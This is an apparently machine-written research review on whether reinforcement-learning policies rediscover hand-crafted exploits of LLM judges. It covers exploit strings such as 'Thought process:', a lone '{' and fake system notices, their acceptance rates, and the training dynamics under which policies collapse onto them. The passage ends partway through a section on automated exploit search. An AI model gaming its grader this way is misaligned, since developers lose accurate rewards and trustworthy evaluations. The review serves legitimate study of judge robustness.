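# Whether reinforcement learning against LLM judges rediscovers hand-crafted judge exploits

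## How an LLM judge becomes a training reward, and what counts as rediscovery

An LLM judge is a large language model that grades the output of another model. Researchers use judges to score benchmarks and to supply rewards in reinforcement learning, where a model writes responses, receives a numerical reward for each, and becomes more likely to write responses like those with the highest rewards. The judge's mistakes affect this training because a wrong response that the judge accepts receives the same reward as a right one.

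Some of these mistakes are very easy to provoke. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) submitted the words "Thought process:" as the complete solution to about 18,000 problems from five test sets in mathematics and general reasoning. The judge also received the problem and the correct answer, with instructions to reject anything unclear or incomplete. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a widely used open model, accepted the two words on at least two thirds of the problems in every set.

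Researchers have since written down many responses of this sort. It is less clear whether a model trained by reinforcement learning against such a judge will find the same tricks, find different ones, or keep solving problems and find none. The answer determines how useful it is for a developer to test a judge against a list of known tricks before training.

### The training loop

Researchers call the model being trained the policy. It assigns a probability to each possible response to a prompt, and training raises some of these probabilities and lowers others.

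*Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) trains a policy, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, for 300 steps per run. At each step, the program draws 32 mathematics problems and the policy writes eight responses to each. If a response puts its answer in a box (a standard formatting command in mathematical writing), a script extracts the contents of the last box. Otherwise, it extracts the last 1,000 characters. The script puts this text into a template with the correct answer and, for some judges, the problem, then sends the completed template to the judge. The judge writes a verdict, which the program converts to a reward of 1 or 0. The training algorithm then adjusts the policy's weights to make rewarded responses more probable and unrewarded ones less so, and the next step starts from the adjusted policy.

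A response that consists only of "Thought process:" has no boxed answer, so it reaches the judge word for word.

The judge's verdict is the policy's only signal of whether an answer was right. To find out whether the policy is improving or only raising its scores from the judge, researchers run a gold check, a more trusted grader whose results the policy never receives. Lyu and colleagues used a program that compares the boxed answer with the correct one. Where no such program is good enough, a stronger language model can serve as the gold check. If the judge's rewards rise while the gold check's scores stay flat or fall, the policy has found something that the judge wrongly accepts.

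Most of the recent experiments use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a training algorithm that compares the responses to one prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's mean. If the judge accepts only one response out of eight, that response scores far above the mean and GRPO strongly reinforces it. If the judge accepts or rejects all eight, the prompt contributes nothing to training. The algorithm has no access to the reason for a verdict. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of grading errors, points out that GRPO amplifies whatever the grader accepts, including false positives.

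Many set-ups add a KL penalty, which penalizes the policy for moving away from a reference model, usually the model it started as. The penalty is named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. It makes it harder for the policy to learn to produce responses that the starting model almost never wrote. A weight, β, sets the strength of the penalty. The lower β is, the further the policy can move from its old behavior to increase its reward, and the more it can learn, good or bad. Lyu and colleagues used no KL penalty.

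### Where judges enter training, and what they compare

The best-known form of this training is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare pairs of responses, a separate reward model learns to predict their preferences, and the policy trains against it. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), a language model compares or scores the responses instead. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) drops the preferences and checks each response against something fixed, such as a known answer or a set of software tests. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 made RLVR popular, and much of its appeal came from the belief that a policy could not easily game a program.

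Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) found in *From Accuracy to Robustness* that commonly used rule-based checkers rejected about 14% of correct answers, typically because of unexpected wording or notation. For example, a rule may fail to match "3 hours" with "180 minutes". Language models handle such cases more flexibly, so researchers added them to RLVR as judges to correct these errors. Huang and colleagues used theirs to review only the responses that the rules had rejected.

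A judge in this position is a reference-based judge, or model-based verifier. Zhao and colleagues write it as a function J(q, a*, o), which takes a question q, a reference answer a* and the policy's response o, and returns YES or NO. The judge only has to decide whether the response's answer agrees with the reference, not solve the problem. Some judges of this type write out a chain of reasoning before the verdict, and others return the verdict alone.

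An open-ended judge has no answer key. It may score an essay from 1 to 10, pick the better of two replies to a medical question, or check which rubric criteria a response meets. Errors are harder to identify in this setting. "Thought process:" clearly does not answer a question about triangles, but a long, confident, heavily formatted reply may score higher with the judge and also be somewhat better. Gupta and Joshi separate two faults that look alike from the outside. The judge can misapply the rubric, or the rubric can reward the wrong things, and a better judge fixes only the first. The gold check is also weaker, since it is usually another language model. In one experiment Gupta and Joshi describe, the policy learned responses that exploited the gold judge as well. For these reasons, a claim of rediscovery is better supported when the judge has an answer key.

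### Exploits that people write, that programs find and that policies learn

A judge can err often without giving a policy anything to exploit. If its mistakes are random, no feature of a response makes them more likely, so training has nothing to reinforce. Gupta and Joshi call wrong acceptances "exploitable" only if they depend on some property of the response and the policy can trigger them often enough for training to reinforce that property. Studies find such properties in different ways, and much of the disagreement over how dangerous judges are comes from treating the results as interchangeable.

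A hand-crafted exploit is a response pattern that a researcher writes or chooses to win an undeserved verdict. For example, Huang and colleagues wrote fake system notices telling the grader to return a positive decision. Researchers can use any pattern they can think of, even one that no model has ever produced unprompted.

A searched exploit comes from an algorithm that queries the judge or reads its internal probabilities, without training a policy. AdvJudge-Zero, for example, searches the judge's output distribution for tokens that flip its verdict. Zhao and colleagues instead searched a collection of 1.5 million short texts for phrases similar in meaning to their known tricks, then tested a sample on the judge GPT-4o. GPT-4o accepted one of these phrases, "mental process", as a solution to some problems.

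A learned exploit is a pattern that a policy learns to produce because a judge wrongly rewards it in training. Zhao and colleagues found one by accident while training a 7-billion-parameter model against Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, using an algorithm older than GRPO and a small KL penalty. During training, responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens and the divergence from the starting model rose sharply. On 5,000 fresh problems, the finished policy answered "Thought Process:" 94.26% of the time, and most of the remaining answers were phrases such as "Let's solve this problem step by step." The judge marked about 90% of this output correct. This is an example of collapse, in which one exploit replaces nearly all responses and true performance is lost.

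The policy found that trick before the researchers compiled their ten "master keys", which complicates the word "rediscovery". Huang and colleagues worked in the same order. After about 450 iterations against a judge they had fine-tuned for the purpose, their policy began to answer with a lone "{" or long stretches of gibberish, and they then expanded these two exploits into 13 families of attack. So in both studies, the crafted list matches the training run partly because the researchers built the list from what the policy had found. A fair test needs a list fixed before the run begins, and preferably a different policy and judge as well.

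### Three levels of match

Whether a policy has rediscovered an exploit also depends on whether "the same exploit" means the same string, the same family of exploits, or the same weakness in the judge.

The strictest standard for rediscovery is a string match. The collapsed policy wrote "Thought Process:", and the list of master keys has "Thought process:". The two differ only in one capital letter, which it seems reasonable to ignore. A filter that blocked this phrase with either capitalization would have caught most of the policy's output.

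A family-level rediscovery follows the same pattern as a known exploit but uses different wording. The same policy sometimes wrote "To solve this problem, I'll follow these steps:", which is not one of the ten keys but is an opening phrase with no work or answer after it. Zhao and colleagues group such phrases as reasoning openers. The boundaries between families are partly a matter of choice. Zhao and colleagues sort their keys into two groups, symbols and openers, while Lyu and colleagues use 14 families and assign a response to one only if the pattern dominates it, so a response with real mathematical work never counts. More outputs count as rediscoveries when the families are broader. Strings in the same family can also differ greatly in their effect on the judge. Lyu and colleagues found some whose acceptance rate was as much as 67 percentage points from their family's average.

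Two exploits match at the level of the weakness when they share no wording or pattern but succeed because of the same defect in the judge. The gibberish that Huang and colleagues saw resembles none of the master keys. Yet neither gibberish nor "Thought process:" contains an answer to compare with the reference, and the judge marks both correct anyway.

This last level is the easiest to claim and the hardest to check, because it depends on an explanation of why the judge erred. Zhao and colleagues suspect that a large judge solves the problem itself, compares its solution with the reference, finds that they agree, and pays little attention to the response. In support, they show that deleting the question from the judge's prompt eliminates most false acceptances on mathematics. But the most vulnerable judge in Lyu and colleagues' experiments, a much smaller model, had no question in its prompt,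 so at least one other defect must also cause false acceptances. The weakness has to be specific, because if it is defined only as "the judge sometimes accepts wrong answers", every learned exploit counts as a rediscovery.

### How a list of crafted exploits can mislead

Crafted exploits overstate the risk of training when a judge accepts them but policies trained against that judge never learn them. Huang and colleagues found that an off-the-shelf judge, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, accepted their crafted responses at high rates, yet the policy trained against it showed no sign of exploiting it, and the rewards stayed close to those of the gold check. One explanation is that policies seldom write such responses, and training can reinforce only what the policy produces. Among 174,760 responses that Lyu and colleagues sampled from their untrained policy, only 19 fell into any of the 14 families.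 They define a pattern's exposure as the expected number of wrongly rewarded responses per step.

To show that the concern is overstated, a study needs a judge with a known flaw, a policy that has not been primed with the exploit, a gold check whose results continue to match the judge's, and a run long enough for the exploit to emerge. Run length is easy to neglect. Lyu and colleagues saw no exploitation within 300 steps with an unprimed policy, but the problem Huang and colleagues describe began near iteration 450. The two studies differ in policy, judge and data, so these counts are not directly comparable, but they suggest caution about short runs that show no exploitation. A clean result also applies only to the policy tested. Huang and colleagues suspect that a stronger policy would have exploited the judge that theirs did not.

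The opposite error is understating the risk, which happens when a policy learns an exploit that nobody thought to craft. There would be evidence of this if a judge passed every probe on the list, but its rewards then diverged from the gold check during training and the responses fit no known family. A monitor built from the known families would miss the exploit, and so would a gold check with the same blind spot as the judge. Lyu and colleagues acknowledge that larger policies may find patterns outside their 14 families. Gupta and Joshi think that tests on fixed sets of responses may understate how often a policy in training produces exploitable errors, and note that no one has measured this directly. Both errors can occur with the same judge if its list includes exploits that no policy tries and omits one that a policy learns.

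Several kinds of evidence bear on which error is more common. Theory addresses which exploits a policy can reach by sampling its own responses, and attacks on fixed judges measure what a judge will accept. Best-of-n experiments, which sample many responses from an unchanging model and keep the one the judge rates highest, help show how far a policy must move before exploitation begins. Only training runs show what policies actually learn. Experiments with planted loopholes test whether anyone can predict the learned exploit, and attempts to harden the judge test whether closing the known loopholes protects later training.

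## Theory: which exploits a policy can reach by sampling its own responses

A policy in training receives verdicts only on responses it wrote itself, so it cannot submit any text it likes, as an attacker can. It also cannot compute which changes to a string would raise the judge's score, which an attacker who holds the judge's weights can do.

Some high-scoring strings are too improbable for a policy to find by sampling. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, used a gradient-guided search to find strings that score highly with Starling 7B-alpha, a reward model that outputs a number instead of a written verdict. Their best string scored 2.24, against a baseline of 0.33 for Llama 2-chat, an ordinary chat model. Their figures imply that Llama 2-chat would write that string with a probability of about 10^−582. At that probability, a training run the size of Lyu and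 colleagues', which draws 76,800 samples (300 steps of 256 responses), would almost certainly never produce it.

Hand-crafted exploits are usually much closer to normal text. "Thought process:" is a plausible way to begin a solution, but it is rare as a complete response because models seldom stop there.

### How training can reach patterns that were rare at the start

GRPO and related algorithms assign each sampled response an advantage, a number that is positive if the response did better than expected and negative if it did worse. The update then raises or lowers the response's probability accordingly. A response that the policy did not sample has no advantage, so training cannot reinforce it directly.

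Training can still change the probability of a response that the policy has never sampled, because the same weights produce every response and the policy writes one token at a time. Suppose a policy answers one problem in 1,000 with a bare claim that its answer is correct, and one in 1,000 of these claims breaks off after the opening phrase. The opening phrase alone then makes up one response in a million and would probably never appear in 76,800 samples. But if the judge accepts the bare claims, training may raise them to half of all responses. If the same fraction still breaks off early, the policy writes the opening phrase alone once in 2,000 responses, or about once every eight training steps, and the judge can start to reward it.

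This route works only if the judge accepts the intermediate responses more often than the policy's other responses. Some exploits may have no such intermediates. If a fake system notice fools the judge only when complete, a partial notice earns no reward, and the policy has to write the whole notice by chance before training can reinforce it.

### Exposure

Exposure combines the two conditions for reinforcement, that the policy writes the pattern and that the judge accepts it. If the policy writes N responses per step, produces a pattern with propensity p, and the judge accepts the pattern with a given false-positive rate (FPR), then

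exposure = N × p × FPR.

The judge that Huang and colleagues fine-tuned accepts a lone "{" on 63% of problems. If 4% of a policy's 256 responses per step were a lone "{", that would be about ten responses, and the judge would reward about 6.5 of them on average.

The untrained policy of Lyu and colleagues fell far short of this. Its samples contained 19 exploits, a propensity of 0.011% for all 14 families combined. Even if a judge accepted every exploit, it would reward fewer than 0.03 per step, or about eight in a 300-step run.

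Because exposure is a product, a pattern the judge accepts half the time can be more dangerous than one it accepts nearly always, if the policy produces it often enough. Attacking a fixed judge measures only the FPR. Exposure also depends on the policy, so it has to be measured again for each new starting model. Lyu and colleagues tested the formula by planting exploits in the starting policy at different rates. In all 12 main runs where exploitation occurred, the pattern with the highest exposure was the first to take hold.

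Small propensities are hard to measure. If a pattern is absent from 4,000 samples, its propensity could still be as high as about 0.075% at 95% confidence, for an exposure of up to 0.19. That bound rules out a fast takeover by the pattern, but not the slower route through intermediate responses.

### How much one accepted response moves the policy

Exposure counts rewarded responses but doesn't measure how strongly each one changes the policy. In GRPO, the size of that change depends on the other responses to the same prompt. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) gives the usual formula for the advantage, which is the response's reward minus the mean reward of its group, all divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

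With eight responses and rewards of 0 or 1, let q be the share that the judge accepts. The group's mean reward is q, so an accepted response lies 1 − q above it. The squared deviations from the mean add up to 8q(1 − q). Dividing by 7, as the sample standard deviation does, and taking the square root gives √(8q(1 − q)/7). The advantage of an accepted response is therefore

(1 − q) / √(8q(1 − q)/7) = √(7(1 − q)/(8q)).

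The advantage of an accepted response is about 1.9 at q = 0.2 and about 0.7 at q = 0.64. The first value of q is close to the average acceptance rate that Lyu and colleagues recorded for their vulnerable judges on hard problems in the first ten steps, and the second is close to the rate on easy problems. Within a single group, the advantage ranges from about 2.5 when only one response is accepted to 0.35 when seven are.

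A false acceptance does the most damage on problems the policy usually fails, because on an easy problem an exploit competes with correct answers that earn the same reward.

A full account also has to include the times when the judge rejects the exploit, since a rejected response has a negative advantage of −q / √(8q(1 − q)/7). If the judge accepts a pattern with probability f, the pattern's average advantage is

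(f − q) / √(8q(1 − q)/7).

The sign of a pattern's average advantage depends only on whether the judge accepts the pattern more often than the policy's average response. The judge accepts a lone "{" 63% of the time (f = 0.63). If it accepts 20% of the policy's responses overall (q = 0.2), the "{" has an average advantage of about 1.0. At q = 0.64, the average advantage is almost zero, so training does not favor the "{".

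As training proceeds and an exploit comes to fill most of each group, q rises toward that exploit's FPR and the exploit's advantage shrinks. Another pattern can then gain only if the judge accepts it more often and the policy still occasionally writes it. Lyu and colleagues saw a second exploit emerge in six runs, each time with a higher FPR than the first. Ranking crafted exploits by FPR may therefore be a poor way to predict the first exploit a policy learns but a better way to predict the one it ends up with.

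### The optimum under a KL penalty

A KL penalty also determines where the policy would settle if training continued until no further change could help. For a single prompt, the policy chooses the probability π(y) of each response y to maximize

Σ π(y)·r(y) − β·Σ π(y)·log(π(y)/π_ref(y)),

where r(y) is the reward and π_ref is the reference model, here the starting policy. The probabilities must add up to 1. At the maximum, moving a little probability from one response to another cannot improve the total, so r(y) − β·log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) must have the same value for every response. Solving for π(y) gives

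π*(y) = π_ref(y)·exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1.

With a yes/no reward, this formula multiplies the probability of every accepted response by e^(1/β), leaves the rejected ones alone, and then rescales them all. If the judge accepts a share q0 of the starting policy's responses to the prompt, then Z = 1 − q0 + q0·e^(1/β), and each accepted response becomes more probable by a factor of

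e^(1/β) / (1 − q0 + q0·e^(1/β)) = 1 / (q0 + (1 − q0)·e^(−1/β)).

This is always less than 1/q0. If the judge accepts 20% of the starting responses, no string can become more than five times as likely. An exploit with a starting probability of 1 in 10,000 would end at no more than 1 in 2,000, however weak the penalty.

The bound gives no protection on a prompt that the model cannot solve. Suppose the judge accepts only one response, an exploit with probability 0.0001, so 1/q0 is 10,000. At β = 0.1, e^(1/β) is about 22,000, so the exploit's weight before rescaling is 2.2, against about 1 for all other responses together. The exploit then makes up 69% of responses at the optimum. At β = 0.2, e^(1/β) is about 148, the weight is 0.015, and the share is 1.5%. The exploit reaches half of all responses at β = 1/ln(1/q0), about 0.11 here, so a modest change in β can determine whether the exploit is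 dominant or rare.

A real run may never get close to this optimum. With eight samples per visit to a prompt, the policy would write an exploit of probability 0.0001 about once in 1,250 visits, but the runs of Lyu and colleagues visited each training problem about four times. For the exploit to become common in such a run, the policy would have to learn it from other prompts.

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Mroueh, 2025) proves that, under repeated GRPO updates with yes/no rewards and a KL penalty, the probability that the verifier accepts the policy's response converges to a level above that of the reference model. With a faulty judge, the theorem guarantees more accepted responses but not more correct ones.

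### Why an unbounded score behaves differently

The bound of 1/q0 depends on the reward having only two values. Kwa and colleagues study rewards with no upper limit, which reward models can produce. They write the measured reward as U = V + X, where V is the true quality of a response and X is the error. Their results depend on whether the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an error larger than x shrinks more slowly, as x grows, than any exponential e^(-tx) with t > 0.

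Kwa and colleagues prove that if the starting policy's reward is heavy-tailed, some policies achieve an arbitrarily high average reward with a KL divergence arbitrarily close to zero. Suppose that the probability of a reward above t is 1/t³, and that a new policy shifts just enough probability to raise this to 10/t. With t = 10,000, the new policy writes responses scoring above t 0.1% of the time, which adds at least about 10 to the average reward with a KL divergence of only about 0.02. With t = 1,000,000, it writes them 0.001% of the time for a similar gain, and the divergence falls to about 0.0003. Nearly all of its responses stay as they were, so the average reward can rise greatly without the policy becoming more useful. They call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

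A judge that answers yes or no cannot cause this, since a response that the policy writes 0.1% of the time can add at most 0.001 to the average reward. The same reasoning applies to any judge with a fixed scale, such as 1 to 10, though the limit differs. Against a bounded judge, the policy has to use an exploit often to gain much from it, which makes the exploit easier to find by reading samples. But a bounded reward does not prevent exploitation, as the unsolvable prompt shows.

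Kwa and colleagues found little sign of heavy tails in the two reward models they tested. The scores of 16,000 responses written by a chat model looked roughly like a bell curve. The best string their search found would be a poor choice for a policy with a KL penalty, because using it 1% of the time would produce a KL divergence of 13.35 and raise the average reward by less than 0.03. They did not search every possible string, so more extreme ones may exist.

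They also prove that if errors are light-tailed and independent of a response's quality, weakening the penalty lets true quality rise without limit. They doubt that this independence holds in practice, because earlier experiments found that true performance fell when policies optimized reward models too hard. Judge exploits clearly violate it. For example, the response "Thought process:" contains no solution, so its reward comes entirely from the judge's error.

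### Do policies inherit errors or amplify them?

At the KL optimum, training raises the probability of every accepted response to a prompt by the same factor, so exploits make up the same share of accepted responses as they did in the starting policy. On this account, the trained policy inherits its exploits from the starting policy, and none becomes more common relative to accepted correct answers.

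*Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026) cites evidence for both inheritance and amplification. Plesner and colleagues, cited for inheritance, found that verifier noise of up to 20% left performance within one point of clean training. Khalifa and colleagues, cited for amplification, found that reinforcement learning amplified exploits that a trace of contaminated training data had introduced. The Plesner result mostly concerns random errors, so it may not apply to judges with consistent faults.

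Three studies from 2026 examine the dispute more closely. All three use a program rather than an LLM judge as the verifier during training, so they offer only indirect evidence about LLM judges.

*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) provides the best evidence for inheritance. Zhang trained a 1.5-billion-parameter coding model with GRPO on 250 short Python tasks, with one of two test sets as the reward. The original set had about three tests per task and let many wrong programs pass, while the hardened set had about 105 per task. Zhang fixed the main comparison and the size of difference that would matter before running it. Training used five random seeds, 400 steps and no KL penalty.

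With the original tests, the policy collected 8.37 percentage points more reward in training. On held-out tasks, however, the policy trained on the hardened tests was only 0.20 points better. The upper confidence bound on this gap was 0.75 points, well inside the margin of 1.5 that Zhang had chosen. About 15% of the programs that the original tests accepted failed the hardened ones, and this share stayed flat throughout training. (An audit attributed about half of these failures to real bugs, and much of the rest to faults in the hardened tests.)

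The false positives were also predictable before training. Zhang drew 16 programs per task from the starting model and recorded how many of those that passed the original tests failed the hardened ones. This measure had a rank correlation of 0.80 with the share of false positives among rewarded programs in training. In a more exploratory analysis, Zhang resampled the untrained models on 11 persistent sources of false positives. On nine of them, the characteristic wrong output was at least as common among the untrained models' false positives as it was after training.

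Training could have amplified these errors, because in about 12% of the groups with any accepted program, every accepted program was a false positive, so GRPO reinforced only wrong code. The errors still did not spread. Zhang repeated the experiment with two other model families, then started fresh 800-step runs with both, and again found no growth, although the test for one family had less than a 50% chance of detecting a four-point rise. The study uses LLM judges only in a separate exercise, to grade programs after the fact.

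*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) shows how correctness can fall while the reward rises. It analyzes gradient flow, an idealized form of training with exact gradients and infinitely small steps. Let p be the share of responses that the verifier accepts and h the share of accepted responses that are wrong. Correctness is p(1 − h). If p goes from 0.5 to 0.6 while h goes from 0.3 to 0.45, for example, correctness drops from 35% to 33%.

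They prove that h grows exactly when

(s_H − s_G)·(s_G − s_N) + h·‖s_H − s_G‖² > 0.

Here s_G, s_H and s_N are the directions in which moving the weights makes correct responses, exploits and rejected responses, respectively, more likely. Moya and colleagues call the second term hack bias. It is never negative, and it increases with h because each update favors exploits more when a larger share of the accepted responses are exploits. The first term, which they call leakage, can have either sign. It is negative when learning to write correct responses instead of rejected ones also teaches the policy to prefer correct responses to exploits. If leakage is negative enough to outweigh the hack bias, h shrinks.

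In a simple simulation, correctness improved when h started at 0.1, rose and then fell when it started at 0.3, and fell throughout when it started at 0.5. Moya and colleagues then trained a small language model, Qwen2-0.5B, to replace the digits in a sequence according to given rules. The verifier checked only the last two digits, and each prompt contained a hint with those digits right and the earlier ones wrong, so copying the hint was an exploit. The researchers had fine-tuned the starting model on a mixture of 30% correct responses, 30% exploits and 40% rejected responses. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the verifier accepted 99.4% of responses to test prompts, but only 2.2% were correct. GRPO can therefore amplify an exploit strongly, but the researchers had made this one very common beforehand.

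Moya and colleagues also prove that no monitor can detect accepted errors from the training record alone, because the verifier's labels would be the same if every accepted response were correct. A gold check works only because it adds information from outside the record. In the digit task, when they labeled a quarter of the accepted responses and used the labels to correct the updates, the final model was right 95.2% of the time.

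Experiments by Li and colleagues suggest why one study found inheritance and the other amplification. The filter argument treats each prompt separately, but a real policy uses the same weights for all prompts. Rewarding a wrong answer on one prompt can therefore make it more likely on the others, and rejecting it on another prompt can make it less likely on all of them.

To measure this, the researchers trained a tiny transformer on 64 multiplication problems with 100 possible answers, few enough to calculate the probability of every answer exactly. For each problem, the verifier accepted the correct answer and one wrong answer. They varied how many problems shared the same wrong answer, from one to all 64. They also planted the wrong answers in the starting model, where they made up 12.8% of accepted responses.

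In GRPO runs with groups of eight, this percentage fell by 10.3 points when each problem had its own wrong answer and rose by 66.3 points when all problems shared one. It switched from falling to rising when about 27% of the problems accepted the same wrong answer. With exact gradients and a small step size, the average rise when all problems shared a wrong answer was only about three points and varied widely between runs, but larger steps again produced a large rise. When Li and colleagues gave each problem its own copy of the model, sharing the wrong answer no longer made a difference.

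Their approximate rule for the direction is similar to the GRPO calculation above. The policy gives a wrong answer some total probability across prompts. Training pushes this total up if the fraction of it on prompts where the answer passes is greater than the overall pass rate. (The exact version also weights prompts by how strongly they influence each other.) Because the pass rate rises during training, a wrong answer can become more common early and less common later.

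Zhang's false positives were mostly specific to one task, and a buggy program for one task is useless on another. In Moya and colleagues' experiment, copying the hint worked on every prompt. Both results fit this account, but only loosely. Li and colleagues offer it as a hypothesis, and their model assumes one identical string shared across prompts, whereas copying hints produces a different string each time.

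Crafted exploits such as "Thought process:" are among the widely shared errors. The judge that Huang and colleagues fine-tuned accepts this string on 61% of problems, so an attack's false positive rate (FPR) is also the proportion of problems on which training would reinforce it. If the account carries over to LLM judges, training should amplify such strings once a policy writes them often enough, at least while the policy's overall pass rate is below the strings' FPR. The main obstacle would then be that the policy rarely writes them at the start of training.

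Which errors a developer fixes would also matter. Li and colleagues planted both a universal wrong answer and a separate wrong answer for each problem, then compared two repairs that removed equal numbers of accepted errors. Accuracy after training was 98.7% when they removed the universal answer and 90.9% when they removed the separate ones. With a larger step size, the gap grew to 38 points.

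## Attacks on fixed judges: what they measure and what they leave out

The simplest test of a judge involves no training. Researchers send the judge responses that are known to be wrong and measure the fraction it accepts, which is its false positive rate (FPR). The FPR doesn't measure how likely a model trained against the judge is to produce such responses.

### Ten master keys

Zhao and colleagues tested ten strings: a blank space, a period, a comma, a colon, "Thought process:", "Let's solve this problem step by step.", and the word "Solution" in English, Chinese, Japanese and Spanish. They submitted each one as the complete response to every problem in GSM8K (grade-school arithmetic), MATH (high-school problems), AIME (olympiad-level problems), and two sets that cover a range of subjects, Multi-subject RLVR and NaturalReasoning. None of the strings answers a problem, so every acceptance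 is a mistake and the test needs no gold check.

The general-purpose judges all received the same prompt. Omni-Judge, General-Verifier and Multi-sub RM, which are fine-tuned for verification, received their own default prompts. The table gives each judge's average FPR over all strings and test sets, and its highest FPR for any single string on any single set.

| Judge | Average FPR | Highest FPR |
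| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3-70B | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Llama-3-8B | 76.9% | 92.0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Omni-Judge | 14.3% | 54.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| General-Verifier | 9.7% | 87.0% |
| GPT-o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% |
| Multi-sub RM | 1.1% | 11.5% |

The averages don't show how much acceptance rates vary by string and problem set. On AIME, General-Verifier accepted "Thought process:" 87.0% of the time and "Solution" 0.1% of the time. Claude 4 Sonnet's average acceptance rate was 0.7% on Multi-subject RLVR but 28.2% on AIME, while GPT-4o's was higher on the easy arithmetic of GSM8K (21.5%) than on AIME (3.6%). A judge that passes a test with a few strings on one set of problems may fail badly with other strings or problems.

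Model size doesn't reliably predict FPR either. Among the Qwen2.5 models, the smallest (0.5 billion parameters) had the lowest FPR, but its verdicts on ordinary responses hardly agreed with GPT-4o's. The FPR rose sharply at 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, fell at 7 and 14 billion, and rose again at 32 and 72 billion.

### Thirteen families of patterns

Huang and colleagues tested more kinds of patterns on fewer problems. They paired each of 471 problems from DeepScaleR, a mathematics training set, with a randomly chosen string from each of 13 families.

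Two of the families, lone symbols such as "{" and strings of 1,000 random characters, have no meaning. Six contain little more than a verdict, such as "True", "yes" repeated 20 times or "C'est correct", in some cases written with look-alike letters or wrapped in web or typesetting code. Two state that the answer is right and give an empty justification, such as "As an AI assistant, I know the answer is correct." The other three are attempts to manipulate the grader by planting a finished verdict, giving it new instructions or imitating a system message.

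Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, the judge with the highest average acceptance rate, accepted 77.9% of the strings that asserted correctness and gave a vague reason. It accepted 44.4% of the lone symbols, 41.6% of the fake system messages and 5.5% of the random characters. These attacks may rank differently by the risk they pose in training, since a policy would probably write a fake system message far less often than an unsupported claim of correctness.

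Some results are hard to explain. For example, Qwen2.5-32B accepted 16.6% of the vague justifications, but Qwen2.5-14B and Qwen2.5-72B accepted none.

Two xVerify judges, fine-tuned to return a verdict without written reasoning, accepted on average only 0.1% and 0.4% of the strings. Huang and colleagues offer two explanations: written reasoning gives an exploit more text to influence, and training on yes-or-no classification may teach a judge to ignore irrelevant features. Zhao and colleagues' results favor the second explanation, because Qwen2.5-72B also returned verdicts without written reasoning in their test but accepted most of the master keys.

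### How the judge's prompt changes the result

The two studies seem to contradict each other about Qwen2.5-72B. Zhao and colleagues found that it accepted the master keys on 78.7% of MATH problems on average. Huang and colleagues found that it accepted 0.4% of lone symbols and 1.2% of all their strings. The choice of strings cannot explain the difference, since both lists include bare punctuation, and the judge accepted a comma alone on 77.3% of the MATH problems.

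Zhao and colleagues show the judge the question, the response (under the heading "Solution Process") and the reference answer, and require a YES or NO with no explanation. Huang and colleagues use two prompts, one with the question and one without. In the second, they show the judge only the reference and an "Extracted Answer", let it reason before its verdict, and tell it to reject nonsense such as a random string.

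Including the question in the judge's prompt is probably the main cause of the high false positive rates (FPRs) that Zhao and colleagues found. When they removed it and changed little else, Qwen2.5-72B's average FPR fell from 78.7% to 2.8% on MATH and from 54.0% to zero on AIME. The lower rates are close to what Huang and colleagues report. Letting the judge reason does not seem to be enough to prevent these errors. When Zhao and colleagues kept the question in the prompt, had the judge reason step by step, and took a majority vote over five attempts, its FPR on MATH was 81.0%.

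This explanation relies on the inference that Huang and colleagues left out the question when they used the 72B judge. They probably did, since they write that they left it out for judges they had not trained, but the models they list there have at most 7 billion parameters.

Leaving out the question does not protect every judge. Without it, Qwen2.5-72B still accepted the master keys on 50.1% of NaturalReasoning problems. A judge also often needs the question on such problems to decide whether two answers mean the same thing. Reasoning before the verdict has mixed effects. With the majority vote, it cut Qwen2.5-72B's FPR on Multi-subject RLVR from 51.4% to 5.3%, but it raised Qwen2.5-7B's FPR on GSM8K from 12.8% to 87.6%.

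The prompt also complicates Huang and colleagues' comparison of their fine-tuned judge with its base model. They take the fine-tuned judge's higher average FPR (18.8%, against 12.3% for the base model) as a sign that training made the judge more fragile. But the fine-tuned judge's prompt included the question and the base model's did not, which may account for some of the difference. Lyu and colleagues kept both prompts, so the same doubt applies to the larger gap they found for "{", which the fine-tuned judge accepted on 63% of problems and the base model on 13%.

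The FPR that matters for training is the one measured under the exact prompt and settings the judge will use to assign rewards. Lyu and colleagues therefore kept each judge's configuration the same in the audit and in training.

### Readings from newer judges

The proprietary models in the table are now several generations old. Two of the newest results come from Lyu and colleagues, who tested open models released in 2026 on Huang and colleagues' 471 problems. They used the prompt that omits the question, with one string from each of 14 families (the 13 above plus reasoning openers).

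Qwen3.6-35B-A3B accepted "{" on 84.7% of the problems, "Thought process:" on 3.2%, a fake system notice on 0.6% and almost nothing else. Qwen3.8-27B accepted "Thought process:" on 1.5%, "True" on 0.4% and no other string. Without "{" in the list, the two judges would have looked about equally safe.

Lyu and colleagues tested Qwen3.6 with extended reasoning switched off, so the model might behave differently with it on. The test used only one string per family, so Qwen3.8 may accept untested strings.

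### Searching for exploits instead of writing them

A short list can miss a string that fools the judge, so some researchers generate strings automatically. *AdvJudge-Zero* (Li, Wu and Liu, 2025) derives them from the judge's own predictions, without starting from hand-written examples.

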